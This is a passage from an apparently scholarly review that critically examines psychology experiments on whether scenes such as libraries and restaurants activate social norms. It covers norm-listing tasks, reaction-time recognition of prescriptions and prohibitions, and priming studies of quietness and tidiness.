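| Being quiet | 32% | 7.5 | Looking at birds | 27% | 6.2 |

The percentages fit groups of 19 people for the library and 15 for the jogging path, which would mean that six people wrote "being quiet". This is the best-known rule of libraries, but it probably came last because participants were listing what they were *allowed* to do, and people don't need permission to be quiet. Perhaps the six who wrote it had run out of permitted actions to list and turned to other norms that were on their minds.

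People also tended to give the popular answers early. Sarathy and colleagues calculate that if people had typed their answers in random order, the average position would have been 4.2 for the library and 4.6 for the jogging path. Reading, studying, walking and running all came well before that. In these two lists, the correlation between the share of people who named an action and its average position works out at about −0.87 and −0.88. Across the top ten norms for all three questions, the 2021 paper reports a much weaker correlation of −0.26 between order and agreement, which means that agreement accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in order.

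A weak correlation could arise even if popular norms were not more accessible. Longer lists have later positions, and people who type many answers are also more likely to include unusual ones. Unusual norms would then have later average positions even if everyone typed their answers in random order. Comparing positions only among lists of the same length would remove this effect, but neither paper reports doing so.

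### Counting specificity by hand

Malle and colleagues counted a norm as specific to a scene if it was in the top ten for that scene and for none of the other seven. The eight lists of ten gave 80 places for each type of norm. Among the prescriptions, five norms appeared on two lists each, and the other 70 places (87.5 per cent) held scene-specific norms. The figure was 66 places (82.5 per cent) for permissions and 39 (48.8 per cent) for prohibitions.

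One could also count norms instead of places. The 80 places for prescriptions held 75 different norms, of which 70 (93 per cent) appeared only once. Both methods are legitimate, but counting norms always gives a higher figure when some are repeated, because it counts each repeated norm only once.

The cut-off at ten also raises the figures. Suppose 30 per cent of people name "take your litter home" for the beach, which puts it sixth, and 15 per cent name it for the jogging path, which puts it twelfth. The norm would count as unique to the beach, although several people also named it for the path. In a group of 20, the difference between tenth and twelfth place may be a single person, so a general norm that ranks near the cut-off in several scenes can easily make the list in only one of them by chance.

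People can also leave a norm off their list because it is too obvious to mention. Prescribed actions are also permitted, yet 30 of the 80 top prescriptions were not among the top permissions for the same scene. Diners are allowed to pay for their meal, for example, but it would be odd to say so. People could omit a norm for this reason in one scene and list it in another, which would make the norm look more specific to certain scenes than it is.

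The results also depend on how finely the coders divided the answers. In the 2017 list for the jogging path, "running" and "jogging" are separate permissions, and the coders also kept "listening" apart from "listening to music". Fine distinctions lower agreement among participants and raise specificity. For example, "be quiet" in a library and "don't interrupt" in a boardroom are two specific norms if the coders keep them apart, and one shared norm if they merge them. The coders' agreement with each other shows that they applied their categories consistently, but another pair with broader categories could have been just as consistent and found less specificity.

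The choice of scenes probably has the largest effect. If the researchers had shown eight eating places, and each list had contained six norms common to all of them and four of its own, only 32 of the 80 entries, or 40 per cent, would have been unique norms. Malle and colleagues raise the same comparison but get the direction wrong, giving the distinctness of the scenes as a reason why specificity may have come out too low. They add that even formal and informal restaurants have different norms, which is true but does not show how many they share.

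These problems make the absolute figures hard to interpret, since the figure of 87.5 per cent is specific to these eight scenes, lists of ten and coders. The contrast between types of norm is more trustworthy, because prescriptions and prohibitions came from the same pictures and went through the same procedure, and the difference between 87.5 and 48.8 per cent is too large for a few coding decisions to explain. A prohibition on a person's list is much more likely than a prescription to apply in other places.

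### Why the published figures differ

Malle's group has published three estimates of how many norms are specific to one scene. In 2017, Sarathy and colleagues reported that only 5 of 56 popular permissions appeared in more than one scene, which seems to leave 91 per cent unique. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that 95 per cent of the prescriptions people mentioned applied to only one scene. The 2021 figures are 82.5 per cent for permissions and 87.5 per cent for prescriptions. In this order, the effect appears to shrink as the researchers gathered more data.

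Most of the difference may come from the counting method. Sarathy and colleagues used the top seven permissions, which gives 56 places. If each of their five shared actions appeared in two scenes, those actions filled ten places, and the 2021 method would give a unique share of 46 out of 56, or 82 per cent, almost exactly the 2021 figure for permissions. The 2019 paper does not explain how its figure was reached, but counting distinct norms instead of places raises the 2021 figure of 87.5 per cent to 93 per cent. Shorter lists might account for the rest, because the 2019 paper gives agreement rates for the top eight norms, not the top ten.

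The three papers are also not three independent confirmations. Sarathy and colleagues credit their listing data, from 100 people, to a poster that Yoed Kenett, Mowafak Allaham, Joseph Austerweil and Bertram Malle presented at a psychology conference in November 2016. The poster's "norm fluency task" used the same eight scenes, 60-second limit and three questions as the 2021 study, and was also run on Mechanical Turk. The 2019 paper describes its listing data only as initial research and gives no sample size. *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts* (Chi, 2021), a conference talk, presented the same kind of task, and Chi is also an author of the 2021 paper.

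Nobody has stated whether the 100 people reported in 2016 are among the 119 reported in 2021. They may be, since the 2017 and 2021 papers both describe a yes/no experiment with 360 recruits, the same scenes and the same questions, which looks like one experiment reported twice. It is therefore safer to count one study of about 120 people and one larger replication, both from the same group of researchers.

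### The replication and its comparison questions

In the replication, Malle and colleagues recruited 120 people for each type of norm and allowed 30 seconds per picture. They replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden" because people may take longer to process a negation, which could explain why they had listed fewer prohibitions. People again named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and gave less specific ones. The 2021 paper covers the replication in one paragraph, and the researchers published no figures for these differences, so one cannot tell whether any of them grew or shrank.

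For prescriptions, the researchers tried three wordings, "should", "obligated" and "required", and found consistent results across them. Malle found that people reliably rank such words by strength, so if participants had been searching their memory for norms of a particular strength, the strongest wording ought to have produced shorter lists. The listing task seems good at eliciting which norms people associate with a place but poor at eliciting how strongly they insist on them.

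The replication also included two questions that were not about norms, one asking what people would want to do in the scene and the other what came to mind. The answers about wants overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinct from them. The answers about what came to mind were very different from the prescriptions. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions had anything in common with a top-ten association. Malle and colleagues conclude that the task elicits norm representations rather than mere associations.

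The comparison with wants is good evidence that people were reporting norms. A diner may want to eat and leave, so if people had been reporting their wishes, few would have written that they were supposed to pay. The comparison with associations is less convincing. A picture of a restaurant is likely to remind people of things such as food, tables and waiters, while a question about what one is supposed to do can only be answered with actions. The two lists would therefore differ even if people had found their "norms" by association. A fairer comparison would ask people which *actions* the picture brings to mind.

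### Norms, or merely what is normal

None of these comparisons separates what people are supposed to do from what they usually do. The two are easy to confuse, as Bear and Knobe found in *Normality*, a study of how people use the word "normal". They asked 92 online participants about 20 topics, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. People put the average for television at four hours but the normal amount at about three.

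Across the 20 topics, the average and the ideal each helped predict the normal amount, with weights of 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. The researchers first put all amounts on a logarithmic scale so that they could compare hours, calories and other units. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 topics, while chance alone would produce this result for about a third of the 20. Bear and Knobe argue that people have a single idea of what is normal, which blends how things are with how they ought to be.

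Someone asked "What are you supposed to do here?" about a picture of a library might draw on this blended idea of what is normal. Reading would be an excellent answer, since it is common in libraries, worthwhile and what the building is for. But nobody demands it, and a visitor who returns a book and leaves without reading has broken no norm. A behaviour can therefore seem thoroughly normal without being demanded, as a norm is.

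The design may encourage such answers. A participant who reads "You are a farm worker doing this" and then sees people harvesting vegetables can answer quite well by describing the picture. "Filling boxes" was among the most popular permissions for the harvest scene in 2017. It was presumably also the workers' job, so the normal activity in that scene was also a duty. Jogging on a jogging path is normal but not a duty, because a person who stands still there is not neglecting anything.

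However, Bear and Knobe tested the word "normal", not "supposed to". The wordings in the replication also reduce the worry somewhat, because it is hard to hear "obligated" or "required" as meaning "usual". But Malle and colleagues reported only that the pattern of results was the same across the wordings, not how many of the actions were the same. A list that began with "read" under one wording might begin with "return books on time" under another.

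Two further questions would largely settle which of the listed actions are norms. Researchers could ask one group what people *usually* do in each scene and compare the answers with the prescriptions. They could then show another group each prescription and ask whether anyone would object if a visitor didn't follow it. If an action is usual but nobody would insist on it, it is a habit or a preference, however many people listed it. Without such checks, the listing studies give good evidence that people share ideas about how to behave in a scene, but weaker evidence that each of these ideas is a norm.

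### A network with a core

In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed that the norms of a setting form a network. Each node is an instruction, such as "return your books", with a value for its normative demand. A link between two nodes gives the probability that both norms become active in the same context. Strong or widely shared norms are at the core of the network, and weaker or less shared ones are at the periphery. They illustrate this with a diagram of the prescriptions people listed for the library, using larger circles for more popular norms.

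They expect the whole network to have small-world properties, meaning that each norm would link to only a few others and norms would form tight clusters, but one could get from any norm to any other in a few steps. Each cluster would correspond to a setting, and norms that belong to several settings, such as cleaning up after oneself, would connect the clusters. If the specificity figures are roughly right, there would be few such connections among prescriptions and many more among prohibitions.

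The proposal rests on the observations that norms people listed for the same scene clustered together and that norms listed earlier were more popular. The relationship between order and agreement was weak in 2021 and may partly reflect the length of people's lists. The clustering is hard to interpret because a diagram of this kind combines the answers of many people. Suppose half the participants imagined the library as a student would and wrote "study" and "sit at a desk", while the other half imagined borrowing a novel and wrote "find a book" and "check it out". The diagram would show two clusters, although no participant had both in mind. Likewise, a large circle shows that many people named a norm, but not that the norm is central for any one of them.

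By 2021 the group had become more cautious. Malle and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence of how norm representations are organised, apart from the correlation between order and agreement. They also left open whether norms are linked to each other in memory or are only brought to mind by the same features of a scene. If they are linked, thinking of "return your books" helps a person think of "pay the fine". Otherwise, she thinks of both because she has noticed the desk where people do both.

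The timing of the answers could help decide between these views. In fluency tests with animals, people tend to produce bursts of related answers, such as several pets, then pause before moving on to another group, such as farm animals. If norms are linked in the same way, lists of norms should show similar bursts. Participants pressed Enter after every answer, so the times should be easy to record. But a participant might also pause while her eyes moved from the shelves to the desk, and then type several norms about the desk. Researchers could reduce this problem by removing the picture after a second or two, so that participants had to rely on memory. Any remaining bursts would be harder to attribute to what participants were looking at.

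## Reaction-time studies: how fast people judge whether an action fits a scene

To measure speed, Malle's group showed people the same eight pictures but supplied the actions, so participants only had to answer yes or no. The main measure was the locality advantage, the time people save when accepting an action from the scene's own list instead of an equally acceptable one from another scene's list.

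In 2017, Sarathy and colleagues reported the results for permissions. In 2021, Malle and colleagues reported results for all three types of norm and called the method the norm recognition task.

### Fourteen actions for each picture

The researchers recruited 360 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them 75 cents each. Every participant saw four pictures. Each picture stayed on the screen, with a question below it, while 14 actions appeared one at a time in random order. Participants pressed F or J to answer yes or no, and the researchers varied which key meant yes. Each answer brought up the next action. There was no time limit and no feedback.

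Each participant answered the same question throughout. The question about prescriptions was "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Should you do this here?" The question about permissions used "allowed" or "permitted", and the one about prohibitions used "not allowed" or "forbidden".

Seven of the 14 actions were local, meaning earlier participants had often named them for that picture when asked the same type of question. The other seven were nonlocal, meaning people had often named them for other pictures. For permissions in the library, the local actions were the seven that people had listed most often, from reading to being quiet. The nonlocal ones were eating (from the beach), walking (the cave), listening (the boardroom), filling boxes (the harvest), washing hands (the public restroom), running (the jogging path) and talking (the restaurant).

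Nonlocal actions can be acceptable. Visitors to a library, for example, may walk and listen. The experiment needs some acceptable nonlocal actions because it compares how long people take to accept local and nonlocal actions.

The researchers left out nonlocal actions that people might confuse with a local one, and actions that would be absurd outside their usual setting, such as checking out books in a public restroom. This left too few nonlocal actions, so they paired some with more than one picture. Leaving out absurd actions and repeating others probably both worked against their hypothesis. Absurd actions would have been easy to reject, which would have made people look better at telling local from nonlocal actions. People also usually read a phrase faster when they have seen it before, so they probably judged the repeated nonlocal actions slightly faster.

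### What people accepted and how long they took

| Type of norm | Yes to local actions | Yes to nonlocal actions | Time to accept a local action | Time to accept a nonlocal action | Locality advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms | 243 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms | 223 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms | −148 ms |

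People accepted local prescriptions and permissions almost every time, and about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones. This is the best evidence so far that seeing a scene helps people recall its norms more quickly. The comparison is fair in several respects, since the same people answered the same question about both kinds of action while looking at the same picture.

Malle and colleagues had predicted that people would take equally long over local and nonlocal prohibitions, but people took 148 ms longer over the local ones. The researchers have no ready explanation. They mention that in an ongoing replication with entirely new scenes, people were equally slow to accept both kinds, so the reversal may be specific to these eight pictures. That would still not explain why people were slow to judge prohibitions and no faster with local ones.

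Rejections took longer than acceptances. On average, people needed 1,552 ms to reject a nonlocal action and 1,738 ms to reject a local one. By type of norm, the averages were 1,443 ms for prescriptions, 1,715 ms for permissions and 1,779 ms for prohibitions. The figures for local rejections are rough because people rejected so few local actions. If the three groups were of equal size, about 107 people made 3,000 judgments of local permissions, and at a rejection rate of 2 per cent, only 60 of those were rejections.

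The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences in participants' speed and scenes' difficulty, but not for differences between individual phrases. A few phrases that people recognise very quickly, such as "jogging" beside a picture of joggers, could therefore produce part of the locality advantage. The pattern was highly consistent across the two sets of four pictures, so one or two phrases are unlikely to explain all of it.

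### Telling local from nonlocal actions

To allow for people who tend to say yes, the researchers calculated d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each action gives a person a stronger or weaker feeling of fit, and that she says yes when the feeling is above her threshold. Her feelings about local actions form one bell curve, and her feelings about nonlocal actions form another of the same width. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and she cannot tell the two kinds of action apart.

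d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the local and nonlocal bell curves, and it can be calculated from the yes rates. On a bell curve, 95 per cent of the area lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. People accept 95 per cent of local prescriptions, so their threshold is 1.645 below the centre of the local curve. They also accept 51 per cent of nonlocal prescriptions, which puts the same threshold 0.025 below the centre of the nonlocal curve. The two centres are therefore 1.645 − 0.025 = 1.62 apart. The same calculation gives 2.054 − 0.385 = 1.67 for permissions and 0.954 − 0.468 = 0.49 for prohibitions.

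Malle and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, and Sarathy and colleagues report 1.49 for permissions. The reported figure for prohibitions closely matches the calculated one, but the figures for prescriptions and permissions are lower than calculated. There are two likely reasons.

Researchers normally calculate d′ for each participant and then average the results, which generally gives a different value from the d′ of the average rates. If a participant has a perfect score, accepting all 28 local actions, the formula puts her threshold infinitely far below the centre. The usual remedy is to count half an error, which gives a rate of 98.2 per cent and a distance of 2.10. This limits how high the best scores can go, and there would have been many perfect scores for prescriptions and permissions but few for prohibitions. The 2021 paper doesn't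 explain how the researchers handled perfect scores.

The rates in the table are also estimates from a statistical model. They describe a typical participant and tend to be a little more extreme than simple averages. In 2017, the simple averages for permissions were 97.2 and 66.1 per cent, compared with 98 and 65 in the table. The averages give a d′ of 1.50, almost exactly the reported 1.49. A difference of about one percentage point in each rate changed d′ by 0.17, because small changes in rates near 100 per cent have large effects on d′.

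Malle and colleagues also conclude that people were less "generous" with prohibitions, meaning less inclined to say yes in general. Their measure of this, β, was 0.37 for prescriptions and 0.71 for prohibitions, where 1 means no inclination either way. But β depends on d′ as well as on the threshold, and it moves towards 1 when people find the two kinds of action harder to tell apart. Dividing the logarithm of β by d′ removes this effect and gives the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between the curves. This distance is about 0.69 standard deviations towards yes for both types of norm, which suggests that people were about equally inclined to say yes to both. The calculation is only approximate because it uses group averages.

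### What a low d′ means for prohibitions

In most memory experiments, saying yes to an item that was not on the studied list is an error. Here, saying yes to a nonlocal action may be correct, so d′ depends partly on how many of the nonlocal actions really apply to the scene. Sarathy and colleagues found that people accepted 99 per cent of local permissions for both the library and the jogging path, but they accepted 43 per cent of nonlocal ones for the library and 75 per cent for the path. The resulting d′ is 2.50 for the library and 1.65 for the path. The path's d′ is lower because more of the nonlocal actions are permitted there, not because people judged it less accurately.

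This weakens an argument that Malle and colleagues make about prohibitions. They consider the objection that people accepted many nonlocal prohibitions because prohibitions apply in more places, as their own lists suggest. They reply that d′ was much lower for prohibitions and that people therefore have "genuine difficulties" telling local from nonlocal ones. But wide application alone would lower d′. Suppose shouting is on the library's list of prohibitions and the researchers offer it as a nonlocal action for the boardroom. Someone who says it is forbidden there too is right, but her answer lowers her d′.

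The wider application of prohibitions explains only part of the difference in d′ between prohibitions and prescriptions. It would lead people to accept more nonlocal prohibitions, but it would not make them accept fewer local ones. Yet people were less sure of local prohibitions, which others had listed for the same picture, and accepted only 83 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent of local prescriptions. This lower acceptance of local actions accounts for 0.69 of the 1.13 difference between the two calculated d′ values, and the higher acceptance of nonlocal actions accounts for the other 0.44.

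Some of this uncertainty may be about how strongly an action is prohibited. Malle found that prohibitions vary in strength, so a participant who thinks that eating in a library is merely frowned upon could reasonably deny that it is forbidden. Her answer would count as a rejection even though she knows the norm and agrees with everyone else about it. Asking whether people would object to the action would have avoided this.

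### How the choice of actions and participants raised agreement

The yes rates of 95 and 98 per cent for local actions are much higher than the agreement in the listing studies, where some of the same actions were named by no more than a third of participants. Part of the reason is that recognising a norm is easier than recalling it, and part is that the researchers chose local actions that many people had named. Nearly everyone accepted the seven most popular actions, but this doesn't show whether they would have accepted an action that only one or two people had listed. A random sample from all the answers would have been a fairer test of how widely people agree about a scene's norms.

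The two experiments also used the same photographs. Someone who lists norms for a picture of people harvesting vegetables is likely to mention what the people in it are doing. A later participant who sees the phrase "filling boxes" would then be quick to say yes because she can see the action in the picture. To rule this out, the researchers could have collected the lists with one photograph of a library and timed the judgments with another.

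Agreement may also be higher because the researchers excluded some participants. Of the 360 people recruited, 350 finished. The researchers dropped 11 who had given more than half of their answers implausibly fast (under 400 ms) or slowly (over 5 seconds). They then dropped another 17 who had said yes to five or fewer of the 28 local actions, judging that these people were uncooperative or had misunderstood the instructions. This left 322 participants.

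Removing people for rejecting local actions can only raise the rate at which the rest accept them, but the effect on the overall rate is small. If the 17 had stayed in and accepted five actions each, the rate would have fallen from 94 to about 90 per cent. There is also some reason to think that they had misunderstood. Everyone else accepted more than half of the local actions, and no participant accepted between 6 and 14. A gap this wide suggests that the 17 were doing something different, not that they held slightly stricter views.

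Some participants may have misunderstood the question "Are you *not* allowed to do this here?" A person who thinks shouting is banned might well answer "no", meaning "no, you're not". If she did this every time, she would reject nearly all the local prohibitions even though she agreed with everybody else. The 2021 paper doesn't report which questions the 17 excluded participants answered. If all 17 were in the prohibition group, keeping them would have lowered the group's yes rate from 83 to about 73 per cent, and removing them was right. If they were spread evenly across the groups, it is less clear what went wrong.

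### What 1.1 seconds measures

People took about 1.1 seconds to accept a local prescription or permission. That includes the time to read the phrase and respond, which the researchers estimate is at least 400 ms, so the experiment didn't measure how long a setting such as a library takes to bring its norms to mind.

At roughly 1.3 seconds per answer, the participant had also been looking at the picture for eight or nine seconds when an average phrase appeared. The library's norms could have taken three seconds to become active without slowing her responses, except to the first couple of phrases. She would also have read several other phrases before an average one appeared. "Reading" and "studying" might have made it easier to accept "being quiet", whether or not the picture had already done so.

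The random order of the phrases makes it possible to check whether the picture activates the norms immediately. If it does, the locality advantage should appear from the first phrase. If activation depends on the other phrases, or builds up slowly while people look at the scene, the advantage should grow during the block. But the researchers have published only averages over all 14 positions.

Experiments can control the delay more precisely. In the brain-recording study *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, participants read the name of a place for one second and later saw a picture of it. In every trial, the name of a behaviour appeared on top of the picture exactly two seconds after the picture did. An experiment that varied this interval from a tenth of a second to two seconds could measure how quickly norms become active by showing how long a scene has to be visible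 before local actions gain their advantage.

In everyday life, recall could be slower or faster than 1.1 seconds. The woman whose phone rings in the library has to think of "take the call outside" herself, but she doesn't have to read a phrase or decide which key to press.

### Why prohibitions might be slower

Malle and colleagues explain their results by the view described at the start, that a setting alone activates its prescriptions but a prohibition becomes active only when someone considers the act. They suggest that permissions work like prescriptions, and they compare this immediate activation to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possible uses that people perceive directly in things, such as sitting on a chair. On this view, prohibitions would have no locality advantage because people have to retrieve them for both local and nonlocal actions.

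The same idea would explain why people were quick to accept permissions but slow to reject them. Saying that an action is not allowed means saying that it is prohibited, so the person has to retrieve a prohibition. Rejecting a prescription is easier because an action that nobody requires may still be allowed.

The negation in "not allowed" explains only a small part of why people judged prohibitions more slowly. The researchers asked half of the group about "forbidden" actions instead. People answered that question about 100 ms faster, but still much more slowly than any question about prescriptions or permissions. If the 100 ms applied evenly, using "forbidden" for everyone would cut the average time for accepting a local prohibition from 1,522 to about 1,470 ms, which is still some 385 ms longer than for a local prescription.

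"Forbidden" also has a negative meaning, and people may find it unnatural to press "yes" to condemn something. This explanation is harder to rule out, though the slow rejections of permissions count against it to some extent. "Are you allowed to do this here?" is a positive question, and "no" is the natural key for a banned action, yet people still took 1,715 ms to press it. Reaching a negative verdict therefore seems to be slow however the researchers word the question.

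A more general weakness of the comparison between prescriptions and prohibitions is that the two groups were different people answering different questions about different actions. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, the same people evaluated the same actions in two ways. Moral evaluations took 3,595 ms on average and pragmatic ones 3,877 ms. Changing the question alone thus made a difference of 282 ms, which is larger than either locality advantage. Malle and colleagues could have asked one group whether shouting is forbidden in a library and another whether one is supposed to be quiet there. Both questions concern the same norm, so any difference in speed would come from whether it was stated as a prohibition or a prescription.

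The missing locality advantage is also hard to interpret because some prohibitions apply in many settings. Suppose a picture of a boardroom does activate a prohibition on shouting. If the researchers took "shouting" from the library's list, it counts as nonlocal, but people would still accept it quickly. They would then judge local and nonlocal prohibitions equally fast, even though the scene had activated both. The missing advantage is evidence against activation only if the scene would not activate the nonlocal prohibitions.

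The eight scenes may also have involved unusually few prohibitions. Malle and colleagues point out that dangerous places might activate more of them. Someone entering a chemistry laboratory or a building site might think first of what she mustn't touch. The researchers expect prescriptions to keep their lead over prohibitions across everyday places in general, but none of their pictures shows an obviously dangerous place, except perhaps the cave.

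### Typical actions may simply be easier to process

People accept local prescriptions and permissions quickly, but these are mostly things that people usually do in the scene. Association alone could therefore speed up responses to the word "reading" beside a library, without any norm. Association also predicts most of the results. Local prohibitions would have no advantage, because people rarely do what is prohibited in a scene. Prescriptions and permissions should give similar results, since both lists consist of typical actions, and people accepted local ones in almost identical times (1,087 and 1,095 ms).

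The recognition experiment does not test whether norms are why people say yes quickly. The later listing study contrasts norms with associations, but it shows only that people can produce norms when asked. A better test would time people as they answer "Do people usually do this here?" about the same pictures and actions. If local actions have the same speed advantage, the recognition experiment is probably measuring how familiar people are with the scene.

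Decision difficulty could also explain why people accepted local prescriptions faster, even if the picture had activated no norms beforehand. People take longer over a judgment when they could go either way, and they accepted only 51 per cent of nonlocal prescriptions, compared with 95 per cent of local ones. However, this explanation fails for prohibitions. People were surer of the local prohibitions (83 per cent) than of the nonlocal ones (68 per cent), so they should have accepted the local ones faster, but they were slower.

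### Forbidden actions that never come to mind

Other researchers have found support for Malle's claim that people in a setting don't usually think about what is prohibited there. *Social norms govern what behaviors come to mind* (2023) reports five main studies and several supplementary ones, with 5,488 participants. People said that norm-breaking behaviours were far less likely to come to mind than behaviours that fitted the situation, even when the norm-breaking behaviour would have satisfied an urge. They also tended to describe norm-breaking behaviours as "impossible". In another study, people were worse at noticing changes to an object relevant to their goal if using it would have broken a norm.

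Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, had found something similar for immoral acts. Adults often treat these acts as impossible when they answer intuitively, but realise on reflection that they are possible. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, which a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data.

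If people leave forbidden acts out of the options they consider, it makes sense that they would take longer to judge one when an experimenter brings it up. But these studies also suggest that a prohibition can have an effect without anyone recalling it. Acceptable options may simply come to mind first and crowd out the forbidden ones, in which case the prohibition does nothing until somebody thinks of breaking it. Or the prohibition may be active all along and keep the forbidden acts from coming to mind. In a field experiment from the 2023 studies, a rule against using laptops in class reduced students' temptation to multitask over the term, while encouraging them to control themselves did not. The rule seems to have changed what students wanted to do, not just what they did. Malle's experiment measured how quickly people can *state* a prohibition, which may be a poor guide to when it starts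 to influence them.

### Stored norms or judgments made on the spot

Malle and colleagues assume that participants already have representations of the norms, which the scene activates. As in the rating studies, participants could also have worked out each answer on the spot. Asked about running in a library, a person might think about what libraries are for, imagine the noise and conclude that running is out of place, without ever recalling a rule against it. She would approve of reading quickly, since that is what libraries are for, and would need more thought to approve of eating. Prohibitions would be slow because she has to imagine the action and its effects on others. This account predicts the same reaction times as Malle's.

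Theorists disagree about what people store when they learn a norm. In Sripada and Stich's model, people have a database of norms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sentence-like instructions would explain how norms can be so specific. But if those sentences were in a natural language such as English, infants and animals could have no norms. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that people follow norms by using models of cause and effect, like those that guide a skilled toolmaker. Matteo Colombo suggests that the brain learns how rewarding different actions are in different environments. On his view, a boy whom librarians have often hushed has learned that talking in a library turns out badly, and he can behave properly there without storing any instruction.

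Westra and Andrews (2023) warn against inferring from rule-like behaviour that people have rules in their heads. They treat the rule as a theorist's useful description of the behaviour, and rule-like structures in the mind as only one possible cause of it. The same caution applies to yes/no answers. If nearly everyone accepts "being quiet" in a library, the rule "be quiet" describes their answers well, but they could have reached those answers in several ways.

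People may judge some actions by recalling a stored rule and others by thinking them through. Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that the mechanisms behind social norms probably vary between norms and between people. Parents and teachers explicitly tell children to be quiet in a library, so many people have probably stored that rule. It is much less likely that anyone has stored a rule about filling boxes there, so participants who judged that action presumably had to think about it.

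The dispute is easier to test with norms that have no obvious reason. People can work out that they should be quiet in a library, but they have to learn which side of the plate the fork goes on. If people judge arbitrary norms like the fork's position as quickly as sensible ones, they are probably retrieving both from memory. If they judge the arbitrary ones much more slowly or quickly, the two kinds of judgment are likely to work differently. The eight scenes are poorly suited to this comparison because most of the actions people listed for them follow from what the place is for.

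Testing actions that nobody has a rule about would also help. One example is doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, which participants judged in the rating study described earlier. If people reject such an action as quickly as one that a familiar rule prohibits, a fast answer is not evidence of a stored norm.

The existing data could also help test whether norms are stored, with some easier to reach than others. If they are, people should accept "reading", which 84 per cent had listed for the library, faster than "being quiet", which 32 per cent had listed, although they accept both almost every time. Finding this order wouldn't settle the dispute, because reading is also the more typical activity and the easier one to justify. But if people accepted both equally fast, that would count against the idea that a scene most strongly activates the norms people list most often.

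## Priming and brain-recording studies: activation when nobody asks about norms

In the listing and reaction-time studies, the questions may have brought the norms to mind. To test whether a setting alone can do this, researchers have to look for signs of a norm while people are doing something else. In priming experiments, they show people a place and measure its effect on a seemingly unrelated task. In brain-recording studies, they look for a reaction to out-of-place behaviour within half a second, before most people could press a key.

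### A library picture and a visit that never took place

Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) proposed in *The Silence of the Library* that people store norms of this kind as associations between a place and a way of behaving there. If so, thinking of the place should make the behaviour easier to think of, even for someone who isn't trying to recall it.

The researchers, both at Dutch universities, first checked that being quiet in libraries is a norm for their students. They asked 66 of them how strongly people important to them thought they should be quiet there. The average answer was 9.02 out of 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.90, so the students largely agreed. This belief independently predicted how quiet the students said they were, but their attitude to quietness and their view of what most people do did not reliably add to the prediction. This is some evidence that quietness in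 libraries is more than a common habit, though it relies on self-reports.

In the first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. Some saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards, some saw the same library but only had to study the picture carefully, and the rest saw an empty railway platform and expected to go there. They then did what they believed was a separate task, pressing a key to show whether each of 24 strings of letters was a real word. Four of the strings were Dutch words meaning "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper". Students who expected to visit the library recognised these words faster than the other two groups. All three groups took about the same time to recognise unrelated words such as "large" and "begin".

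The second experiment repeated these conditions with 69 students but measured how loudly they spoke. The students read ten words aloud into a microphone, supposedly to help design new communication systems. Those who expected to visit the library spoke about 1.4 decibels more softly than the others, which is roughly 15 per cent less sound pressure. The difference between men and women was more than twice as large, at 3.2 decibels. The students spoke at an ordinary volume, since their 83 decibels, measured ten centimetres from the mouth, would fall to about 63 at a metre.

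The third experiment was about manners in an exclusive restaurant. The researchers showed 42 students pictures of 20 places for 400 ms each, followed by a word such as "tidy", and timed them as they judged whether the word described how one should behave there. A month later, the students saw a picture of either the restaurant or a railway platform, expected to go there, and ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. Those expecting the restaurant cleared crumbs from the table about three times as often. In this group, students who had been faster to link the restaurant with good manners a month earlier tended to clear crumbs more often (a correlation of −0.65 between response time and clearing). The correlation was only −0.10 among those expecting the platform.

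Aarts and Dijksterhuis report no standardised effect sizes, so the last column gives rough estimates of the difference between groups in standard deviations. These estimates come from their test statistics and assume that the groups were about equal in size.

| Measure | People | Expecting to visit the library or restaurant | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise silence words | 50 | 524 ms | 578 ms (expecting the station) | 1.0 |
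| | | | 568 ms (library picture only) | 0.8 |
| Loudness of voice | 69 | 83.16 dB | 84.48 dB (expecting the station) | 0.7 |
| | | | 84.62 dB (library picture only) | 0.7 |
| Times clearing crumbs | 40 | 1.79 | 0.60 (expecting the station) | 0.8 |

These effects are large for such a mild intervention, but the estimates are imprecise. With about 23 people per group, an estimate of 0.7 is compatible with a true effect between about 0.1 and 1.3.

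The restaurant experiment has two further weaknesses. The students had already answered questions about how to behave in that restaurant, so they were not entirely unprompted, although a month had passed. It is also debatable whether an exclusive restaurant expects guests to clear the table, since the waiters usually do it. The students may have become tidier in general.

### Why the goal to visit mattered

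Seeing the library made no measurable difference to students who didn't expect to go there. Aarts and Dijksterhuis argue that the goal of visiting a place makes it relevant, and its norms then become active without the person intending it. Someone who walks past a library on the way to lunch has no reason to lower her voice, and calling up the rules of every building she saw would waste mental effort.

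This could help to reconcile the experiments with Malle's. His participants weren't expecting to visit a beach or a boardroom either, yet they accepted the local actions faster. The question "Are you supposed to do this here?" invites people to imagine themselves in the scene, which may have had the same effect as a goal of visiting. If so, a picture of a place brings its norms to mind when people think about acting there, but has little effect when they only look at it.

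This explanation does not easily account for the students lowering their voices before the visit, in a laboratory cubicle where the library's norm did not apply. If people activated norms only when they were useful, the students should have spoken normally until they reached the library. The result is easier to understand if expecting a visit makes people think about the place in general, including its quiet.

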